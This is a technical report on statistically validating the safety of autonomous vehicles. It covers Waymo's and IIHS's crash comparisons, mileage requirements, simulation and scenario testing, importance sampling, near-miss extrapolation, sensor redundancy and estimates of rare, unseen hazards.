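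Bishop and colleagues ask only whether the system will get through the next stretch of operation without a mishap. If assessors are 92% confident beforehand that the system has no dangerous design fault, then after any period without a mishap they can be 95% confident that five times as much further operation will also be free of mishaps. A fleet of constant size that has run safely for two months can therefore run for ten more at that confidence. A fleet that grows at a steady rate accumulates operation faster, so a first year without a mishap supports only about another year and a half. This method suits a driverless train or a truck in a mine better than a car sold to millions of people, since few assessors could be 92% confident that such a car has no dangerous fault.

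### Waymo's record so far

Waymo is the only company in the United States that publishes the mileage of its driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares its crashes with a benchmark, an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of the same cities. The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that federal rules require, and the data on human drivers' crashes come mostly from police records.

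In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions in federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 to decide whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), this was necessary because companies had to report even a car that scraped its underside on the way into a car park, while about half of crashes involving human drivers go unreported. The researchers kept 64 driverless Waymo crashes over about 50 million miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* puts this at 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

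| Comparison | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury (Waymo) | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo) | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Police-reportable crash (IIHS) | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60% to 76% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals allow for chance in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human figure as exact, so they are somewhat too narrow. Even so, none comes near zero, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference in crashes that hurt people on city streets.

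The 95% reduction attracts the most attention but is based on three crashes. Waymo uses police reports to confirm serious injuries and marks a case as unknown when it cannot get the report in time. Two more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to 91%.

The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where the benchmark predicts 404, and 7 with pedestrians, where it predicts 93. They had 88 front-to-rear crashes, where it predicts 169, and these make up almost half of the remaining crashes. Better software can do only so much to prevent other drivers from hitting the car from behind, which helps explain the smaller reduction. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40% less often.

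### Differences between cities

The two studies broadly agree on Phoenix and Los Angeles and disagree sharply on San Francisco.

| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction in injury crashes (Waymo) | Change in police-reportable crashes (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% lower |
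| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% lower |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% higher |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | Not studied |

Waymo's crash reduction differs between cities mostly because the human benchmark varies by a factor of more than three, while Waymo's crash rate varies little. The reduction is largest in San Francisco because the benchmark is highest there. That benchmark includes adjustments for where in the city Waymo drives and for unreported injury crashes.

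The IIHS figures cover minor crashes as well as injuries, and an earlier period. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the low San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police. If people there seldom report minor damage, the recorded crash rate for human drivers is too low, which makes Waymo look worse by comparison. This explanation is plausible but untested. Austin's sample was small, and the 4% increase could easily be chance. Anyone making a safety case for a particular city should therefore not use the national percentage, and should name the benchmark they use.

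### What the record says about deaths

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to the 275 million that the zero-failure rule requires for deaths. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would have died over that distance. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo car, the record would fall just short of 95% confidence. A single death would raise the required distance to 435 million miles.

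The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways and country roads and counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts its own vehicles involved in crashes. Waymo has published benchmarks for fatal crashes but does not yet report a separate result for them. It says it has driven too few miles for that result to be statistically significant.

A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since speeding and drunk or distracted driving contribute to both. It does not prove that deaths fell, because a rare fault at high speed could kill people while barely affecting the injury count. Waymo also cites a simulated reconstruction of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistic the simulation was.

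### Most of the miles came after release

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 but did not report its first million driverless miles until February 2023 (Waymo, 2023).

| Date | Total driverless miles |
|---|---|
| Public launch, 2020 | Under 1 million |
| Early 2023 | 1 million |
| End of 2024 | About 50 million |
| End of 2025 | 170.7 million |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million |

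The figure for the end of 2025 comes from *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). More than a third of all the miles were driven in the first half of 2026. The people who approved the launch had none of this evidence.

According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles in autonomous mode by 2020, and billions more in simulation. A test driver must have been aboard for nearly all of the road miles, so the crash record reflects the combined performance of the car and an alert person. Developers also count *disengagements*, the times a test driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning but reject it as a basis for safety decisions.

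Waymo's first million driverless miles were too few to show whether its cars crashed more or less often than human drivers. Waymo counted two collisions serious enough to report to the police, so the true rate could have been anywhere between about 0.2 and 7.2 per million miles. That range includes the human rate of 4.06 that IIHS later calculated.

Waymo now says that the figures it publishes are a check after deployment and are not meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough. It decides that before each release, using its safety case. This is reasonable, but it means that Waymo's impressive record is only indirect evidence that the next release is safe enough.

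### A new release, a new city or a new kind of road

Burton argues that developers have to restart the test whenever they change the function or its surroundings. Waymo takes nearly the opposite approach in its public figures, which combine all its driverless miles regardless of the cars' software and hardware. It replies to critics that dividing the miles would weaken the statistics, that recent miles dominate the total, and that researchers have long combined different manufacturers' systems when studying a technology such as automatic braking.

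Combining data from different releases is reasonable for measuring the overall effect of Waymo's service, but it can hide a bad release. A release that caused injury crashes at three times the usual rate over 5 million miles would add about seven crashes to the 183, raising the combined rate from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles.

Zhao and colleagues propose a compromise: the more confident assessors are that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the more weight they give to the old version's miles. Their example starts with the same strong prior as before and 69 million miles driven by the first version without a death.

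| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If a team is 99% confident that a new version is at least as safe as the old one, the new version needs 19 million miles of driving. At 80% confidence, it needs more driving than the old version did, because the strong prior confidence in safety applied only to the old version. The same calculation applies to a move to another city. The 99% is an input to the calculation, so the team has to justify it by other means. It might be able to do so for a corrected map, but is unlikely to for a retrained vision system or a city with snow.

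Waymo's record on city streets does not provide a crash rate for freeways. Its comparison covers only surface streets, and its benchmark also excludes freeways, because the company has driven few freeway miles so far. Its cars have been very successful at avoiding crashes at intersections, which freeways don't have. On a freeway, speeds are higher, stopping takes much longer, and the car may have nowhere safe to wait. The city record is still evidence that the developers are competent and that the sensors work.

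A large fleet does make it possible to check a new release quickly once it is on the road. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 560,000 miles a day. At the benchmark rates, the zero-failure rule gives these times for a single release used by the whole fleet:

| Outcome | Miles without one | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 0.8 million | A day and a half |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 14 million | 25 days |
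| Death, at the 2013 national rate | 275 million | 16 months |

A company could detect a large rise in injury crashes within days, but it will probably have replaced the software long before it has enough data to draw statistical conclusions about deaths. People in and around the cars bear the risk while the company collects the data.

### Objections to the comparison with human drivers

Streetsblog USA regards the average human driver as far too low a bar. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and many would expect a machine to match a careful driver. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. The closest substitute is an insurance comparison. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent car models, which tend to have better safety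 equipment. This comparison controls for the car but not for whether the driver was sober and attentive. To match Waymo on injury crashes, careful drivers would need a rate below a fifth of the average, a demanding standard that some may meet.

Another objection is that Waymo corrects the injury crash rate for human drivers upward to account for unreported crashes. It uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, and acknowledges that the share may differ between cities. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments use no correction, so the main conclusion does not depend on it.

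Some of the benefit could come from empty cars, since a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployment also fell by 82%. This is a good reply, but it does not show how much of the fall in injuries comes from empty seats.

The precision of the comparison with human drivers depends almost entirely on the number of crashes in the smaller group. Waymo shows that once the human group has driven more than 100 million miles, adding more miles to it hardly changes the interval. It is therefore a mistake to object that 271 million miles are too few because Americans drive trillions each year.

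Comparisons can also go wrong in the other direction. Police data for 2022 show 1.9 crashes per million miles in the United States, but 3.3 vehicles in crashes, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 makes robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as they should.

Objections about what the figures leave out are harder to answer. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its car. If a stopped robotaxi causes two other vehicles to collide, federal rules may require a report, but the comparison excludes the crash. It also excludes cases where a robotaxi blocks an ambulance. The benchmark does not account for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and neither the Waymo data nor the benchmark includes much driving in snow. Remote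 staff also helped the cars, including during the San Francisco power cut.

Waymo's critics can check much of this because the company publishes a downloadable crash list and mileage data, and has had its methods peer reviewed. IIHS is independent of Waymo but had to use Waymo's mileage data. IIHS found the federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion, and Teoh and colleagues think that reading every crash description by hand will be unsustainable as fleets grow.

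IIHS judged 50 crashes of Cruise vehicles and 10 of Zoox vehicles serious enough to report, but it could not calculate a crash rate for either company because it did not have their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage and covers every company that files reports. This comparison can show that a relatively small share of a fleet's crashes happen at junctions, but not whether the fleet has few crashes overall. To apply any of the calculations above to a new operator, a regulator would first have to require it to disclose its mileage.

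## Choosing test scenarios and using simulation

A developer preparing a first launch has no driving record like Waymo's, because Waymo drove most of its miles after release. The usual alternative is to pick situations likely to cause trouble and stage them on a test track or in a simulator. Testers learn more from each staged situation than from an uneventful mile, but the result depends on which situations they picked.

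### Three weaknesses of physical tests

In his 2020 article for the University of York, Simon Burton explains why road tests of automated driving are hard to learn from. Testers cannot set all the conditions that matter, may be unable to tell what state the system was in when it failed, and find it hard to reproduce the failure in the laboratory. Burton says simulation addresses all three problems, which slightly overstates what it can do.

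| | Public road | Test track | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test control | Very little | Good for dummies and vehicles, poor for weather | Good for anything the simulator models |
| Insight into why the system acted | Limited to what the car records | Better, because testers know where everything was | Better still, though learned software stays hard to explain |
| Repeatability | Almost none | Good for a single manoeuvre | Good if the timing is exact |

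Simulation helps most by giving testers more control over test conditions. They can stage dangerous scenes, such as a child running out from behind a van, without hurting anyone. Because the simulator holds the true position of every object, they can also see whether the camera software failed to detect the child or the planning software failed to respond to her. But if the camera software is a neural network, they still don't know why it failed to detect her.

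Making simulated tests repeatable takes more work than people expect. Another University of York account describes a simulator that processed only about 57 seconds of real-time data each minute. The lag accumulated, and the execution cycle varied between tests, so the same test did not run the same way twice. When engineers changed the software and got a different result, they could not be sure the change had caused it.

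Burton points out that gaps in the specification also make it hard to define what counts as passing a test. Someone therefore has to decide whether a simulated crash is a failure, for example when a pedestrian jumps out two metres ahead of the car and no driver could have stopped.

### Scenarios drawn from recorded driving

Developers often start with recordings from cars already on the road. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the approach behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one of their scenarios, another vehicle partly blocks the lane. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

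1. Collect the recorded encounters of this kind.
2. Describe each one with a few numbers, such as how far the other vehicle sticks into the lane, its angle and the car's own speed.
3. Fit a probability distribution to each number, and work out how the numbers vary together.
4. Draw new encounters from these distributions and run them.

In the third step, testers can easily underestimate risk by treating related conditions as independent. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also makes the road slippery. If testers sample detection distance and friction independently, they will produce too few cases in which the car detects an obstacle late and brakes badly.

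When testers replay a recording directly, the other vehicles in it cannot react to what the new software does. If the software brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind may drive straight through the simulated test vehicle. Testers therefore need a model of how people respond, which adds another possible source of error.

Old recordings are also of little use for judging new sensors. Werling and colleagues use BMW's customer fleet to learn how traffic behaves, and a smaller development fleet to learn how the latest sensors perform. They re-create rare encounters on a test track. In their example, the team re-enacts the blocked lane 1,000 times with values drawn from the fleet data, and stores the raw sensor data to run through each new version of the software. The stored data can be used to check what the software detects but not how the car drives, because different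 steering would have changed what the sensors recorded.

A team must also decide which conditions to vary. Covering arrays ensure that chosen combinations appear in the tests, while *factor screening* estimates how much each condition matters. Werling and colleagues illustrate screening with four conditions that might affect a sensor's detection distance: the other vehicle's offset, its angle, the car's speed and rain.

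The imaginary team first changes one condition at a time and leaves the others at their low values. After 100 experiments, it finds that offset and speed matter and that angle apparently does not. It then tries all 16 combinations of high and low values six times each. These 96 experiments show that angle does matter and narrow the uncertainty by about a third.

Werling and colleagues generated the data from a known formula, so the source of the error is clear. In the formula, the other vehicle's angle has no effect at low speed and a large effect at high speed. The first plan varied that angle only when the car was driving slowly, so repeating it would have made the team more confident in the wrong conclusion that the angle doesn't matter.

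### Searching for failures

Random sampling rarely produces a crash if the system is reasonably safe. *Adaptive stress testing* instead uses a program to search for crashes. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it for a system that prevents collisions between aircraft, and researchers later applied it to cars.

The simulator advances in small time steps. At each step the search program chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian speeding up or a burst of sensor noise. When the run ends, the program receives a high score if the car collided. Otherwise, the further the car stayed from a collision, the lower the score. The program also loses points for each unlikely disturbance, in proportion to the logarithm of its probability. Over many runs it learns which sequences of disturbances score well.

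The penalty keeps the search realistic. Suppose one crash happens when a pedestrian steps out, with a probability of 1 in 100, and the sensor then drops two frames, with a probability of 1 in 10 each. The whole sequence has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A crash that happens only if a pedestrian sprints, stops and reverses might have a probability of 1 in a billion. The search ranks the first crash higher, and engineers should fix that one first.

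The search program outputs a list of plausible failures. The length of the list depends on how long the program searched, so it can't be used to estimate how often the car will crash. An empty list is only weak evidence that the car is safe, since a different search might have found failures.

Some recent work uses language models for more of this process. *AutonomyLens* (2026) proposes a loop in which language models turn a developer's intentions into scenarios, run the tests and interpret the results, which then shape the next round. Background knowledge, such as wind models, guides the choice of scenarios. The paper cites a 50% to 80% saving in effort, but that figure comes from early interviews with practitioners, not from measurement.

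### Sampling dangerous cases more often

A safety case needs a failure rate as well as a list of failures. *Importance sampling* can supply one without wasting most of the runs. The tester runs dangerous cases more often than they occur in traffic, and then gives each result a smaller weight to compensate. If encounter *x* has probability *p(x)* in traffic and *q(x)* in the test, then after *N* runs

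estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where *F* is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't.

In a hypothetical example, a car drives on a motorway where other vehicles merge into its lane. In real traffic, 99.9% of merges are gentle and 0.1% are sudden. The tester simulates 10,000 merges, half of each kind.

| Merge | Share in traffic, *p* | Share of runs, *q* | Weight, *p/q* | Crashes | Crashes × weight |
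|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 100 | 0.2 |

The estimate is 0.2 / 10,000, or one crash in 50,000 merges. Without the weights it would have been one in 100. A tester who sampled merges as they occur in traffic would need about 5 million runs to see 100 crashes, so the method reduces the number of runs by a factor of 500.

That saving depends on the gentle merges being safe. The car had no crashes in 5,000 of them, but by the zero-failure rule this only shows, with 95% confidence, that it crashes in fewer than about one in 1,700. If the rate were that high, the total would be 30 times the estimate. A single crash in a gentle merge would have multiplied the estimate by 11. The tester needs other evidence that gentle merges are safe, such as a large number of ordinary test miles.

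Now suppose that one merge in 10,000 involves an unlit trailer at night, and that the car hits half of them. The true crash rate is then about one in 14,000 merges, 3.5 times as high as the estimate. If the tester gave unlit trailers no probability, *q* is zero and no run will contain one. A million more runs would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still be too low.

Giving the trailer a tiny probability is hardly better, because the estimate will usually be too low and occasionally far too high. If the trailer appears in one run in a million, a test of 10,000 runs has a 1% chance of including it. If it does appear and the car hits it, that one crash carries a weight of 100 and pushes the estimate above one in 100.

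A tester can fix this by giving every known danger a reasonable share of the runs. The fix is impossible if nobody included unlit trailers in the traffic model, because *p* is then zero as well. Importance sampling lets testers measure the dangers in a model with fewer simulation runs, but it cannot find dangers the model omits.

The best-known demonstration is Feng and colleagues' *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the simulated vehicles around the car to make dangerous moves at the right moments, and reweighted the results. Such training normally works poorly because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the program nothing to learn from. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and connected the critical ones. They reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times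 faster than with ordinary sampling. They also tested a real automated car on tracks with virtual traffic around it.

The speed-up of up to 100,000 times is relative to simulating ordinary traffic with the same model of human driving. It measures how much sooner a tester gets the model's result, which will still be wrong if the model's drivers are more careful than real ones.

### Simulators that learn from recordings

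Engineers build a conventional simulator by hand from road geometry, vehicle physics and sensor models. A learned world model is instead trained on recordings and generates what the sensors would show next, given what the car does. In 2025 the British company Wayve presented GAIA-2, which generates matching video for several cameras and lets the user set the weather, the time of day and the positions of other vehicles. In February 2026 Waymo announced a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which produces laser-scanner data as well as camera images.

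Such models make it easy to create scenes that no test fleet has recorded, such as the unlit trailer, provided someone thinks to request them. But a convincing video of a trailer at night is not evidence that a real one reflects laser light in the same way, and testers cannot learn from it how common such trailers are. If the developers train the world model and the driving software on the same recordings, both may have the same gaps.

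### Checking a simulator against reality

Burton wants developers to validate a simulator before they use its results to justify less real driving. They can sensibly start with its parts, comparing simulated radar echoes or braking distances with measured ones, and then move on to whole manoeuvres. A teaching page on roboticlab.eu recommends test tracks for this second step, because testers can repeat a lane change or an emergency stop under the same conditions and compare the result with the matching simulation. If the two differ, they can work out whether the planner, the position estimate or the brakes are responsible.

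Testers should decide in advance which quantity to compare between the simulator and the real car, and how large a difference they will accept. Overall agreement can be high even when the simulator misses most failures. Suppose a team runs 1,000 manoeuvres both in simulation and with a real car, and the real car fails 10 of them. If the simulator predicts two of those failures and raises no false alarms, it agrees with the real car on 99.2% of the manoeuvres despite missing eight of the ten failures.

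Good agreement between simulated and real failures is evidence only about the conditions in which the team compared them. Suppose two simulators differ only in that one models the spray behind lorries and the other doesn't. On a dry track they give identical results, and both match the real car. The team cannot learn from dry tests, however many it runs, which simulator to trust in heavy rain. It needs either tests in spray or a physical reason to think that spray doesn't matter, and it can have neither for a condition that nobody has identified.

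*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm for removing debris from orbit, with 20 formal requirements. Some looked satisfactory in simulation, but the researchers then tried a physical testbed and ran into the limits of the hardware. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares several kinds of test and identifies conditions under which failures in one do not occur in another. A team can use such findings to choose which simulated results to check on the track first.

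Regulators accept simulation where it matches reality well. The BMW Group reports that Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, has recognised its virtual crash tests for approval, after an audit by the inspection company TÜV SÜD. Crash tests are easier to simulate than traffic because the speed and barrier are fixed in advance and the simulator has to predict how a known structure deforms, whereas a traffic simulator has to predict how people behave.

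### Combining simulated and real results

A small number of real tests can correct a large number of simulated ones. Suppose that a team measures how much room a car has left after an emergency stop. In 40 track tests the average is 2.1 metres. For the same 40 cases the simulator gives 2.6 metres, and for 10,000 cases from the whole ODD it gives 3.0. The team adjusts the track result by the difference between the two simulated averages:

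2.1 + (3.0 − 2.6) = 2.5 metres.

This helps more when the simulator follows reality closely from case to case. If both sets of results have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9, the corrected figure is about as precise as one from 200 track tests. Any constant error in the simulator cancels out.

However, the 40 cases have to be a fair sample of the 10,000. If the track was never icy, the correction contains no information about ice. The method also helps little with rare crashes, because 40 track tests will probably include none, which leaves nothing to correct.

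Werling and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence differently. They take the frequency of encounters from the customer fleet and the performance of each sensor from tests, then use simulation to calculate how often the combination leads to an injury. They then check which inputs affect the result most, so the team can see where more data would be worth the money.

### Learning from near misses

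Even with good simulation, some real driving is still necessary. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing it and found that all had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace it. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective. Several of the ten methods count events that are more common than accidents.

A car falsely predicts collisions more often than it brakes needlessly, because most false predictions do not trigger emergency braking. Suppose one in 100 does, and the car is allowed to brake needlessly once per 10 million kilometres. It is then allowed one false prediction per 100,000 kilometres, which testers can check much sooner. They also have to show that the share is one in 100 for the current software. Recordings from an older system can help only if the new system would make the same kinds of false prediction on the road as it does on those recordings.

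*Extreme value theory* goes further and extrapolates from near misses to collisions that have not happened. The tester picks a measure of danger, such as the smallest gap to another vehicle, and a threshold that counts as a near miss. A standard result says that, under fairly general conditions and for a high enough threshold, the share of near misses that go beyond it by more than *y* is approximately

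(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* sets how quickly the tail thins out. When *ξ* is zero, the expression becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose a fleet drives a million miles without a collision. It comes within 2 metres of another vehicle 1,000 times, within 1.5 metres 100 times and within 1 metre 10 times. Each half metre cuts the count by a factor of ten, so extrapolating two more steps to zero distance gives 0.1 collisions per million miles, or one every 10 million miles, which is ten times as far as the fleet has driven.

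The extrapolation is very sensitive to the last few near misses. The table keeps the first two counts and changes only the third.

| Times within 1 metre | *ξ* | Implied distance per collision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.1 | 33 billion miles |
| 10 | 0 | 10 million miles |
| 15 | 0.1 | 1.2 million miles |

When the expected count is 10, chance alone could produce 5 or 15. An assessor should ask for the whole range, because the middle row alone does not show that the data are compatible with a car many times more dangerous.

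The usual calculation treats near misses as independent. If 60 of the 100 closest ones happened at the same badly marked junction, the tester has much less information than 100 independent near misses would provide. The method also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses, which is true for a car that sometimes brakes a little late but not for one that fails to detect a pedestrian and hits her at full speed without braking. A car with that kind of fault can have an excellent near-miss record before its first fatal collision.

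### The argument from redundant design

If a car has several ways to detect a pedestrian and they rarely fail together, testers can examine each one separately and calculate how often the combination fails. Werling and colleagues give an example with a camera, a laser scanner and a radar. The car brakes if at least two of the three detect the pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians.

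To avoid claiming that the first sensor never fails, they add one failure and two trials to each count, which gives failure probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails to brake with probability

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011,

or about one in 90,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the car as a whole, the team would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure. The design therefore reduces the data by a factor of about 100. This figure is an illustration with made-up counts. Werling and colleagues did not measure it on BMW's car, and they warn that their examples sacrifice some realism.

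Failures in an autonomous vehicle are not always independent. Radar and laser software can both have trouble telling a stationary object from its background, so they may miss the same object. The condition that causes a failure can also impair the backup. If steering fails on a slippery road, the car may try to stop in its lane, but it will take longer to stop because the road is slippery.

Even rare shared causes of sensor failure can matter. If two of the sensors fail together in one encounter in 10,000, the car fails to brake about ten times as often as calculated. The 1,000 test encounters have a 90% chance of including no such case.

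*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives a formula for this. If two detectors each fail with a small probability *p*, and their failures have correlation *ρ*, the probability that both fail is about ρp + p². The table applies the formula to two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 500.

| Correlation between failures | Both miss the same pedestrian |
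|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 42,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 4,900 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 830 |

In the last row, the second detector hardly helps. Gottschalk and colleagues found correlations of about that size when they trained pairs of neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs. Networks trained on the same images had correlations above 0.7. Using separate training images lowered the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.66, while using a different network design made almost no difference. Training the networks to fail on different images could remove the correlation, but made each network worse.

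These were simple networks that received the same picture. A camera and a radar work on different physical principles and should share fewer failures, so we cannot infer from these experiments how correlated failures are in a real car. The experiments do show that a supplier cannot establish independence just by training two networks separately.

In their most favourable case, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that proving safe perception directly would take 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost more than €1.1 trillion. Using two independent detectors would reduce the number to about 52 million. But proving statistically that the correlation between the detectors' errors is low enough would take about as many images as the direct test. Butler and Finelli described the same obstacle for separately written aircraft programs.

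Evidence that the sensors fail independently therefore has to come mostly from knowledge of how they work, supported by tests of conditions that might make them fail together. In BMW's example, testers would park a vehicle in front of a cluttered background and check both the radar and the laser scanner on the same run.

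## Estimating what the tests have not shown

A car can pass every test its maker planned and still be dangerous in situations the tests left out. Testers will soon encounter all of those situations if there are only a few kinds. But if there are thousands of kinds, each very rare, even a long test reveals only a small part of the danger, and fixing that part hardly makes the car safer.

### Rare hazards of many kinds

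Hazards that are individually rare can be common in total. If there are 1,000 kinds of hazard that a car can't handle, and each arises on average once in 100 million miles, the car meets one every 100,000 miles. A test of 1 million miles will include about ten such events, most likely of ten different kinds. Suppose engineers fix the car's response to all ten, and it passes every time they stage those hazards on a test track. The other 990 kinds remain, so the car still meets one every 101,000 miles, an improvement of about 1%. A new road test of 50,000 miles would have a 61% chance of encountering none of them.

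The result depends on how many kinds of hazardous event there are. In each row of this table, the car starts with one hazardous event every 100,000 miles, and the engineers fix every kind they see in 1 million miles of testing.

| Kinds of hazard | How often each arises | Kinds found | Miles per event after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once in 1 million miles | 6 | 272,000 |
| 1,000 | Once in 100 million miles | 10 | 101,000 |
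| 100,000 | Once in 10 billion miles | 10 | 100,010 |

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) makes the same point with larger numbers. Koopman imagines testing a car for a billion miles when it meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the testers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, they see 1% of them, and fixing those only increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

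Car engineers can overlook this kind of risk because they usually judge hazards one at a time. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the industry tends to treat a vehicle as safe once no individual hazard presents an unreasonable risk, and ISO 26262 does not explicitly require calculating the total risk. A thousand hazards that each arise once in 100 million miles may be intolerable together, even if each looks tolerable alone. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding up the risks.

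The same paper lists robotaxi incidents that have so little in common that teaching the software to handle one does not prepare it for the others. One car following a long articulated bus tracked its front half, ignored its back half and drove into it. Another drove into a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete, and another dragged downed power lines along the street. A concert overloaded the mobile network and stranded a group of cars on an unrelated street.

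### Why progress slows down

Some hazards are much rarer than others, so early success in testing can be misleading. Suppose that half the hazardous events come from 10 common kinds, each arising once in a million miles, and half from 1,000 rare kinds, each arising once in 100 million. If the engineers repair each kind as soon as the car first meets it, they halve the total rate after 3.4 million miles. Halving it again takes another 66 million miles. Anyone who extrapolated from the early trend would expect the car to be ready much sooner than it would be.

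A distribution has a *heavy tail* when rare events make up a large share of the total. The blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that developers who simply drive, wait for a failure and fix it could fail because of such a tail. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares this with studying a lottery from a sample of a million tickets. The sample will probably contain no million-dollar prize, although the big prizes are the reason people play.

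The calculations above also assume that every repair works. Koopman cites a March 2026 press report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one learned system handles everything from sensor data to driving decisions.

A weak point in the argument is that nobody has counted the kinds of hazard. Koopman himself puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his slides. One repair may also remove many hazards, so there may be far fewer repairs to make than strange situations. For example, his team found that an early vision system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain and no construction sites. Better training data could fix the problem for both raincoats and safety vests.

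However, a car's training set could include every common object in a scene without the car learning what they mean in combination. A pedestrian may rest a hand on the pole of a stop sign, and a construction worker may hold a stop sign on a pole. The car should drive on once the pedestrian has crossed, but it should wait for the worker to turn the sign around.

The number of kinds of hazard matters more for predicting how quickly a car can become safer than for measuring how safe it is now. Waymo's injury record puts an upper bound on the total danger on the streets where its cars drive, whether that danger comes from ten kinds of hazard or ten thousand. A developer without such a record needs another way to tell which row of the table applies to its car.

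### Estimating the share of kinds still unseen

Repeats provide a clue. In the first row of the table, the ten or so events fall into only six kinds, so the tester sees some kinds more than once. In the other two rows, nearly every event is the first of its kind. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, turns this clue into a number. If *N* is the number of recorded events and *N₁* is the number of kinds that appear exactly once among them, then

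chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N.

The reason is that the next event is in much the same position as a record taken out of the file. The kind of that record would be new to the file exactly when no remaining record is of the same kind, which is true of *N₁/N* of the records.

Suppose a company has 10,000 records of surprises, and 400 kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is 400/10,000, or 4%. If the fleet collected those records over 10 million miles, it averaged one surprise every 1,000 miles, so the company should expect a new kind about every 25,000 miles. The method doesn't require a list of the missing kinds or a guess at how many there are. But it doesn't measure how dangerous they are, so the 4% could be odd-looking traffic cones or children the car fails to see.

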